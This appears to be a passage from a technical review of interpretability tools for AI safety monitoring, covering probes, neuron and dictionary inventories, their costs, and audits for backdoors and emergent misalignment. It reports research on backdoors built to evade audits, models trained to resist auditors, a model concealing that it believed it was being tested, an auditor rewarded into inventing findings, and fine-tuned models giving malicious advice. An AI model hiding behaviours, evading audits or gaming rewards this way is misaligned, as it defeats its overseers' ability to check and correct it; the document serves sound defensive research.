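In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs improve probes that detect harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, experiment notes). They trained the probes on prompts with some jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's refusals) and tested them on prompts with different ones.

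On unfamiliar jailbreaks, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and SAE probes did worse. Smith and colleagues had expected the SAE to help, because an ordinary probe can put a little weight on every dimension and so pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while a probe that reads only a few meaningful dictionary entries has less opportunity to do so. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about SAE probes on other classification tasks. Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research because of this and other work.

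Goodfire, which has used SAE probes to find personal information in text for Rakuten, objects that such evaluations mostly involve well-defined tasks, good labels and little change between training and test data. SAEs might do better in messier conditions. The objection is weaker against the DeepMind experiment, where the jailbreaks changed between training and test data and SAEs were expected to have an advantage.

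A developer who has no labelled examples of the hazard can still use an SAE entry. But the entry can fail to activate on cases that a more specific entry has absorbed, as the "starts with S" entry did on "short", and a rare hazard may have no entry.

### Neurons chosen without labels

Neurons are another starting point when there are no labels. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested them as detectors of harmful text in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automated description and the words its output promotes.

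The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, two other methods that need no labelled examples, but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples. Once someone has described the neurons, reading them takes almost no extra computation, so they could serve as a first monitor while a developer collects labels to train a better one.

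The neurons did better at steering. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which SAEs had failed to do in AxBench. One possible reason is that later layers already respond to a neuron's output vector whenever the neuron is active. Training a probe, by contrast, only ensures that its direction separates two sets of activations.

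Neurons are at a disadvantage in detection because each one reads the residual stream at only a single token's position. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out that a neuron therefore can't compare tokens or identify which one is harmful. If someone asks how to make a bomb and then says it is for a film, attention layers must combine those two facts before any MLP neuron can respond to both. A neuron that seems to detect harm is responding to a signal already in the stream.

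The same work chooses "safety neurons" with the help of a direction. It first finds a refusal direction in the residual stream. For each neuron, it then averages what the neuron writes over the tokens of a response:

average output = (1/*T*) Σ *a*ₜ × *w*

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *a*ₜ is the neuron's activation at token *t* and *w* is its output vector. The neurons whose output points most strongly along the refusal direction count as safety neurons. If a neuron's average activation is 2 and its output vector has a component of 0.3 along that direction, it contributes 0.6 towards refusal. This method selects neurons by their effect, but any error in the refusal direction also affects which neurons are selected.

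### What a good detector may be responding to

A probe finds whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be the hazard. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for harmful intent and another for alarming words. In the training data, harmful requests have the values (1, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0). Subtracting the averages gives the direction (1, 2), and a cut-off of 2.5 separates the two groups:

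| Prompt | Harmful intent | Alarming words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training example | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Harmless training example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless question with alarming words | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful request in plain words | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probe classifies all its training examples correctly, but it flags the harmless question and misses the plainly worded request. Alarming words contribute four of the five points it gives a harmful training example. If the later layers use only the first coordinate to determine refusal, most of the score comes from a number that doesn't affect refusal. The activations still represent the alarming words because the model uses them for other purposes, such as writing a relevant reply.

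This does not harm monitoring as long as alarming words and harmful intent occur together, but the probe fails when they don't. It matters immediately for steering, because pushing the activations along the second coordinate would not change whether the model refuses.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured how much of a probe's success comes from words alone. The researchers trained probes on XSTest, a dataset where alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. They measured AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four models, the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, while the best classifier that saw only the text scored 0.728, so the probes clearly relied on more than the words.

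On OR-Bench, a second set of prompts written by other people in a different way, the probes' scores fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. For one model, the probe beat the classifier by only 0.03, which is within the uncertainty. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't.

The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining them, to distilled models, which had learned from the outputs of stronger models. The probes flagged 38–68% of the same harmless prompts. These prompts are much more confusing than ordinary traffic, so false alarms would be far less frequent in everyday use. But the results show that a probe can keep working after the model changes and still need a new cut-off.

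*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) looks for neurons behind refusals in models that handle both pictures and text. It warns that a probe trained on harmful and safe content may learn to recognise weapons. To reduce this risk, it labels each example by whether the model refused. However, it keeps only harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered, so a probe could still separate the two groups by content. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with equally harmful ones that it answered would be a stricter test.

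Besides using the probe, the method replaces the activations of the candidate neurons to see whether they affect refusal. It then ablates neurons in several rounds to find backups that take over when others are removed. Causal tests like these can't show how often a unit would raise a false alarm, so a developer has to measure that separately.

### False alarms from overlaps and second meanings

A direction that the model actually uses to represent a hazard can still raise false alarms, because other features overlap with it. In the pentagon example, two active features together produced a signal for a third that was absent. Suppose two harmless features each occur independently in 1% of exchanges, and both overlap with a "deception" direction enough to pass the cut-off when they occur together. That would happen in one exchange in 10,000, causing 100 false alarms per million exchanges, ten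 times the number of hazardous exchanges in the base-rate example. A large model could have many such pairs.

Raising the cut-off removes some of these false alarms but also makes the detector miss weaker signs of the hazard. Training a probe on harmless examples that contain the overlapping features is more precise, because the probe can learn to subtract them. This may partly explain why trained probes beat units chosen by description, which nobody has adjusted to ignore such features.

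A neuron's second meaning can also cause false alarms. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap described has one clear role in the model's output, but if it were used to detect password cracking, it would also fire during conversations about Bible study. A monitor that reads only the activation cannot distinguish the two contexts.

Rare second meanings, like the tornado mode that Tigges and colleagues found in a Colorado neuron, are the hardest to notice. If a neuron for a hazard also responded to something unrelated that came up in one exchange in 10,000, a test on 1,000 harmless prompts would probably not include it. The neuron would raise no false alarms in the test, then 100 per million exchanges in use.

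Reading several neurons can help if their other meanings differ. Suppose two neurons each catch 90% of hazardous exchanges, and each has a second meaning that comes up once in 10,000 exchanges. If their errors are independent, an alarm that requires both neurons to fire still catches 81% of hazardous exchanges, and second meanings cause a false alarm only once in 100 million exchanges. But the errors of neurons with related triggers would not be independent. Cammarata's account of how neurons grow predicts that a neuron's extra meanings lie close to its main one, so two neurons for the same hazard could easily fire on the same harmless conversations.

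## Looking for hazards nobody has named: coverage, cost and auditing

A developer can train a probe or choose a neuron only after deciding what to look for. If nobody has thought of a hazard, there are no labelled examples of it and no word to search for. Developers then have to start from a list of what the model represents, which a person or another model can check for anything worrying.

### Two kinds of inventory

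A network's neurons form a finite list. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and everything its MLP layers add to the residual stream is the sum of those neurons' contributions. Studying neurons also doesn't require training a second model to untangle the network, which appeals to Cammarata because researchers can study the network itself.

But the list can include every unit and still miss concepts. If a concept exists only as a combination of neurons, as Arabic script did in the one-layer transformer, no single line of the list corresponds to it. A dictionary can have an entry for such a concept, but someone has to choose the dictionary's size, and a hazard could lie in the part of the activation vector that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

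### What an inventory costs

A gated neuron has three weight vectors (gate, linear input and output), each as long as the residual stream is wide, so

number of neurons = MLP parameters / (3 × width of the residual stream)

Llama 3.1 8B has about 5.64 billion MLP parameters and a residual stream 4,096 wide, which gives about 459,000 neurons. A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 90% of them in its MLPs, and a residual stream 8,000 wide would have 37.5 million.

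The table below also rests on these assumptions:

- Every description costs 4.6 cents, the price Choi and colleagues paid per neuron in 2024. Collecting activations from a larger model would cost more.
- Every layer has its own dictionary. Llama's 32 dictionaries have 131,072 entries each. The large model has 60 layers, with 34 million entries per dictionary, as in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet.
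- On each token, 20% of Llama's neurons matter, close to the share for the largest Gemma 3 model. In the large model, the router selects 3% of the neurons and 12% of those matter.
- On each token, 100 entries per dictionary are active in Llama and 300 in the large model.

| Inventory | Units | Cost of describing them all | Units to read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 458,752 | $21,000 | 92,000 |
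| Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries | 4.2 million | $193,000 | 3,200 |
| Large model, neurons | 37.5 million | $1.7 million | 135,000 |
| Large model, dictionaries | 2 billion | $94 million | 18,000 |

The dictionary figures leave out the cost of training the dictionaries. Covering only one layer of the large model would cut the cost to $1.6 million but would miss anything that doesn't show up in that layer. If a full description of a model takes a trillion entries, the upper end of what OpenAI expected for GPT-4, the descriptions alone would cost $46 billion.

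Neurons are therefore much cheaper to describe, but a dictionary gives a monitor far fewer units to read on each token. Neither is practical to read in full. If each description is 20 tokens long, checking one token of Llama's text would mean reading 1.8 million tokens of neuron descriptions or 64,000 tokens of dictionary descriptions. Anthropic reports that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of dictionary activations, many of them about syntax or word choice. To reduce this number, its researchers averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn before applying the SAE. With 300 active entries at a time, a 500-token turn would then give 300 activations to read instead of 150,000. But averaging can hide a short hazardous passage, as it did for the linear probes on long prompts.

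A more realistic monitor would search the descriptions once, pick out the worrying ones and watch only those units. At ten seconds per description, a person would need about 1,270 hours to read the descriptions for Llama's neurons and 104,000 hours, or roughly 50 working years, to read the large model's, so a language model would have to do most of the search.

A newly trained model needs a new inventory, but after fine-tuning a model, a developer can look only at what changed, an approach called model diffing. Anthropic compares this to the tools programmers use to review the 50 lines that changed in a program rather than all million. If a developer trained four large models a year and made ten fine-tuned versions of each, describing every neuron in all 44 models would cost about $76 million, while describing only the four new models would cost $6.9 million. But model diffing can't reveal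 a hazard that was already in the original model.

At these prices, any company that can train a trillion-parameter model can afford a description of every neuron, but it is harder to tell whether the descriptions would reveal the hazard.

### Why a label for every unit is not enough

A hazard may lie in a combination of units that each look harmless, like the three neurons that detect "social security" only together. Searching for such combinations quickly becomes impossible, and testing even single neurons takes a lot of work. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a project on the open model Qwen3-8B, pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down by adding or subtracting the neuron's output vector, and prompted the model with "Who are you?" each time. This took 1.9 million replies, including retries at lower strengths. Of the 884,736 final replies, 34,220 described the model as someone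 or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

This test does not depend on anyone's description of the neuron, but it used only one question, and no human checked the labels that Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the replies. The pushes were also up to 1.25 times the residual stream's typical size, so they may have caused behaviour that the neuron never causes in normal use. Testing every pair of neurons in the same model would take 98 billion combinations, not counting the choice of direction for each push. Shilov and colleagues avoided testing every combination by looking for neurons that are important on the same prompts, but their groups explained only about a tenth of prompts.

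Hazards could also go unnoticed in weak activations. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron fires, the more precisely a description predicts its activation. If a hazard depends on a direction in the residual stream reaching a value of 5, one neuron could supply all of it by firing strongly, or 50 neurons could each supply 0.1 by firing weakly. A monitor that ignores weak activations would miss the second case. Descriptions can also leave out a neuron's less common meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that single-pass methods struggle to describe neurons that respond to several concepts, and use several cooperating agents instead.

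An inventory of MLP neurons also leaves out attention. If an attention head copies a password from a confidential document into a reply, every neuron involved might have a harmless description. Researchers have begun to catalogue attention separately. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lets users browse more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, but a list of heads doesn't explain how they affect neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined effect of several heads in GPT-2 Small as a linear summary of the surrounding text. This revealed first-layer neurons that depend on context, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, which someone who looked only at the word on which it fires could easily miss.

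The method works mainly from the model's weights, with one sample text for calibration, so it doesn't need a text that makes the neuron fire. That is useful against backdoors, because an attacker will choose a trigger that is unlikely to occur in tests, and the description of a neuron that responds to it may be accurate about everything except the trigger. testingthewaters proposes judging explanations on unfamiliar inputs by whether they predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

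Even a correct label for what activates a unit may not describe what the unit does. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two similar-looking dictionary features for "green". Such features can be active on the same prompt but feed into entirely different later features, so that only one affects the answer. Listing the later features each one feeds into helped tell them apart, but only modestly improved a language model's predictions of which features would change the output when steered.

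### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

The best-known case in which a dictionary led researchers to an unexpected explanation involves emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues used this term after they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. When someone needed money quickly, the model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

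To find out what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million entries on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the entries by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 entries and kept the ten that most increased misalignment without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. Steering the fine-tuned models with these ten entries in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

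The strongest of the ten, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened a type of character the model had already learned from its training text, and that the character's other habits came with it. A probe trained to detect insecure code would not have revealed this.

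The toxic persona entry perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It also gave an early warning when the researchers mixed correct and incorrect training examples. Its activation rose substantially with only 5% incorrect data, when the misalignment score was still zero. The score became positive only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The entry was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0% on the same misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

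However, Wang and colleagues knew what behaviour they were looking for, and used it both to choose the prompts and to score the steering. To test how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out misalignment. The toxic persona and three sarcasm entries were still in the top 100. At 4.6 cents each, describing those 100 would cost less than $5, compared with about $97,000 for the whole dictionary. But an auditor would then have to recognise which of the 100 mattered, and the researchers had no way to do the steering step without a known behaviour to measure.

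They also point out that brief fine-tuning on narrow data makes the relevant change stand out more than usual. Real post-training is longer and broader, so it would change many more entries for harmless reasons. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem by also fine-tuning a model on harmless data from the same domain. If an entry rises by 0.5 in the misaligned model and by 0.4 in the harmless one, only the difference of 0.1 counts. The method keeps the 200 entries per domain that rise most, but a person still has to read the entries' descriptions and make the final selection.

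*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts persona directions before any misaligned model exists. Interventions on these directions changed the behaviour, and the researchers checked them against matched random directions. A developer could therefore start monitoring such directions before fine-tuning, but only because earlier work had suggested that personas were worth monitoring.

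### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

Shone and Dunlap applied the same idea to neurons, comparing every neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used open models that researchers had deliberately given a backdoor, emergent misalignment, or traits acquired through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data generated by another model, even though the data has no obvious connection to the trait.

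The researchers looked for the neurons behind each trained behaviour and built auditing methods that use the weights to search for it, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. If this holds more widely, descriptions written for the original model will often still apply. That would make the less resource-intensive way of repeating an inventory more plausible.

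This is direct evidence that neurons can help an auditor who has not been told what to look for. It doesn't yet show that neurons are better than dictionary entries, because Wang and colleagues studied different models and measured success differently.

To compare models, an auditor also needs an original they trust and a change small enough to search. Harabor and colleagues describe why this is difficult for "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the direction that makes the model refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. Their weights all differ from the original on purpose, so a difference alone doesn't show whether someone also added a backdoor.

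### Success rates in recent audits

Several audits from 2026 measured how often auditors catch a planted behaviour, but the auditors had different information. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reviews two of these audits. In one, an auditing agent had the fine-tuning data and could question the models from before and after fine-tuning. It flagged the model in 56.2% of its audits of eight harmful fine-tunes, at a threshold that gave 1% false positives on five harmless ones. In the other, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could read a model's weights and run it, but had no original to compare it with. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of 114 models that had been backdoored by editing a few neurons in the last MLP layer.

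At the first audit's error rates, if one fine-tune in 1,000 contained a backdoor, only about one in 19 flagged models would have one. Five harmless fine-tunes are also too few to represent all the ordinary reasons a model's weights change. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* measures false positives better by testing a language model on many updates to a single model, including enough clean ones to bound the false-positive rate. The language model receives a one-page summary of the weight change and a brief explaining what the update was supposed to do.

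*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) most directly compares ways to look for what fine-tuning changed in a model. It extracts a few directions per layer from the difference in weights, and others from the difference in activations on ordinary text. It translates each direction into a ranked list of words, using either the model's own output matrix or a version of the J-lens, so the sources of the directions can be compared separately from the methods of reading them. The tests include backdoors designed to evade particular methods. The score is useful for comparing methods, but it can't be used to determine whether a model has a backdoor. The comparison also doesn't show how well single neurons would work, because both sources give directions.

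Some audits need no inventory. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a behaviour and measures how fast the model learns it, because a model that already has the behaviour should learn it faster. This can confirm that a model has a behaviour, but only one that an auditor already suspects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to match the suspect model's activations and looks for prompts on which the two still differ. When the researchers tried to train backdoored models to hide the difference, the backdoors worked less well. This method requires a full fine-tuning run for each suspect model.

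Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in sentences instead of listing units. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from that description. The description covers the whole vector, so researchers don't have to choose between neurons and directions in advance. Agents with this tool did better than the baselines on a benchmark that required them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without access to that model's training data.

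The same tool helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings. However, the tool is trained to produce descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true, so an auditor has to check them.

High success rates on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong biases in a model's activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject of the fine-tuning from them, even on unrelated text. A behaviour acquired gradually in broad training might leave no such trace.

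People can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. Rosu and Wang (2026) report in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that AuditBench showed the auditing systems developers use in practice largely fail on models trained to resist them. When they trained their own auditor, which questions models rather than reading their activations, it first learned to invent alarming findings because these earned a high reward. They kept false positives low by including harmless models in later training. An auditor that searches an inventory for anything suspicious would need the same check against harmless models, because some of the millions of descriptions will always sound alarming.

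### When an auditor could say that a feature is absent

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence only to the extent that it would have found the feature if it were there. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses an audit with a detection rate of 56% and a false-positive rate of 1%. After a clean result, the probability is

(0.10 × 0.44) / (0.10 × 0.44 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 4.7%

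so the audit roughly halves the risk. If someone had hardened the model so that the audit caught only 10% of such behaviours, a clean result would lower the probability only to 9.2%. With a detection rate of 99%, it would fall to about 0.1%.

To justify a detection rate like that, an auditor would have to plant many hazards as rare, subtle and widely spread over units as the one in question, and show that the search finds nearly all of them. Nobody knows how to match planted hazards to one that hasn't been named. Planted hazards also tend to be easier to find. The clearest results in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, for example, came from backdoors that the researchers had trained into the models.

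The auditor would also have to show that the inventory accounts for the model's behaviour on the inputs where the hazard matters. Testing on a large amount of ordinary text isn't enough. If a unit causes no harm in 10 billion randomly chosen tokens, it probably causes harm on fewer than three in 10 billion tokens of similar text, but someone who knows a trigger can put it into every prompt.

A dictionary can't yet meet this standard because a missing entry may only mean that the dictionary was too small, that other entries absorbed the concept, or that the concept was too rare for the SAE to learn. A list of neurons can include every unit, but nobody has shown that neuron descriptions are accurate at weak activations and on unusual inputs, or established an upper limit on how many neurons a hazard could be spread over.

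A model can easily appear to lack dangerous knowledge that it still has. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested lowered the models' scores on questions about it, but seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In the methods whose effects generalised, the hiding appeared to work much like a backdoor. Lee and colleagues (2025) had already found that a few steps of fine-tuning can restore behaviour that unlearning had suppressed.
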